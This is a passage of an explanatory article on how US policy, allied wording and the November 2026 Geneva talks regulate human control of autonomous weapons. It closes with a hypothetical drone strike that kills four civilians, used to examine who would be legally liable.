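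If each of ten types of robot could direct each of the other nine, there would be 90 combinations to review. The Pentagon aims to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within about ten days, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. At that speed, 90 reviews in a row would take almost two and a half years.

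According to the same release, the armed services will not repeat a safety review of a counter-drone weapon unless a material change creates a new risk. A similar rule for linked robots could reduce repeat reviews by exempting a new carrier, while still requiring a review when a scout starts selecting targets. It would work only if the army counted a change in who or what selects the target as material, even when no hardware had changed.

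### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without giving a number. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and situations. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require steering it by hand.

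The directive is more specific about the machines, which must complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Operators also need adequate training and controls they can readily understand. A tester could fail a system because its operator can't follow twelve drones on one screen, but the directive sets no maximum number of drones per operator.

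Senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons covered by the directive before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this when the military need is urgent. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, if they target equipment and not people. An army could therefore put automatic guns on its supply robots to shoot down drones without a senior review of each design.

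President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public by late November. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they might learn of one before the public does.

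An unpublished April revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That may describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

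Congress could turn parts of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't specify what that judgment involves. The House version is less specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes final passage of the new rules as uncertain.

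America's allies use similarly open wording. The Cove lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". That phrase doesn't specify how many robots a person can meaningfully control either, though it sounds stricter.

### The Red Cross proposal and the Geneva conference

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that directly target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed in 2021 to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

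The limit on scale comes closest to a maximum number of weapons per person. A rule could, for example, allow each activated weapon no more than five engagements before a person has to authorise it again. But one person could activate twelve such weapons and start up to 60 engagements. To limit the number of weapons per person, the rule would have to count all the weapons that person directs. Because it applies only to autonomous weapons, it would also not cover drones whose operator selects every target, even if the operator has only a few seconds for each decision.

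A UN expert group on autonomous weapons included similar limits on targets, duration, area and scale in its 2023 report, but only as measures states should take when necessary. Anews reports that by November 2026 the group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but had not decided whether they would be legally binding.

That decision was one of the main issues at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ran in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

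About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua, citing The Guardian, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, although Ukraine's army is among those with the most to gain from autonomous drones.

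The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Support looks broader in the UN General Assembly, where 163 states backed a committee resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument. That resolution needed only a majority, and backing an instrument doesn't commit a state to making it binding.

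Supporters of a treaty argue that existing law leaves too much room for interpretation, that people can't predict well enough what autonomous weapons will hit, and that armed groups and criminals may get them. The United States argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian harm. Both could be right, depending on the weapon and where it is used. A drone that searches for tanks may be safer than artillery in an empty field but more dangerous than a piloted drone in a town.

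Some observers want states to negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. This would prevent a single state from blocking the text, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined, and the countries that opposed binding rules in Geneva would be unlikely to join.

### Who answers for four deaths?

In a hypothetical case, a commander orders an attack on two rocket launchers in a field. A road separates the field from a village, which the commander marks as off limits. The orchestrator puts the boundary on the wrong side of the road. An operator supervising eleven other drones looks at the map for 20 seconds and approves the plan. A carrier robot drives a drone to the edge of the area and launches it. The drone loses its link, mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a rocket launcher and hits it on the road, killing four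 civilians.

| Who | What a court would need to find | Where proof may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Intent to attack civilians, knowledge that civilian harm would be clearly excessive, or failure to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime | The commander meant to hit launchers, and no subordinate committed a crime |
| Operator | The same intent or knowledge for a war crime; carelessness for a lesser offence under national law | The operator had too little time to notice the wrong boundary |
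| Developer | Knowing help with a crime, or a defect that caused the deaths | The army approved the design, or changed the settings |
| State | Its forces carried out the attack and breached an international duty | The army took every feasible precaution |

The case against the **commander** is weak if this was the software's first such mistake. At the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. The court can also hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if someone under their command committed those crimes. Neither the orchestrator nor the carrier robot can commit a crime, and the operator made an honest mistake.

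The commander's legal position is worse if earlier tests had revealed the fault. Suppose the software misplaces the boundary in one order out of 100 and the unit gives 20 orders a day. Over 15 days, the chance of at least one wrong boundary is about 95%. A commander who knew this and ordered no extra checks could face charges of negligence under national military law. But a commander can know that some order will probably go wrong without knowing that a particular order will kill civilians. Some international judges have accepted recklessness as enough for certain war crimes, and a prosecutor could argue that ignoring the test results was reckless.

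Responsibility can also be unclear when the software copies the order correctly. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search for them one by one and break the law in doing so, it is uncertain whether the commander is responsible, having approved only an attack on the original formation.

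To judge the **operator**, a court would need to know what the screen showed and what else the operator had to attend to. If the boundary was obviously wrong and the other drones were idle, 20 seconds may have been enough to notice the error. If several drones were requesting strikes at once, the fault lies more with whoever assigned twelve drones to one person. The operator's tendency to trust the software would help explain the mistake but might not excuse it.

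The **developer** would be easier to sue than to prosecute. The families would have to show that a defect moved the boundary and that the drone would otherwise not have hit the lorry. In the United States, a contractor can often avoid liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A developer that hid the one-in-100 error rate would lose much of that protection. If the carrier, the drone and the orchestrator came from three companies, each could blame the others' software.

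The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so nobody has to prove that a particular soldier intended the deaths. The families or their government would still have to show a breach, such as failing to test the orchestrator or giving the operator too little time for a feasible check. Even then, there may be no court that can hear the case, because states are usually immune in each other's national courts.

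There could therefore be nobody to punish under criminal law if each person made a small, honest mistake. The same can happen when an artillery crew receives wrong coordinates, but the orchestrator and the robots add places where mistakes can happen and people who can plausibly blame someone else. The state could still compensate the families without admitting a breach.
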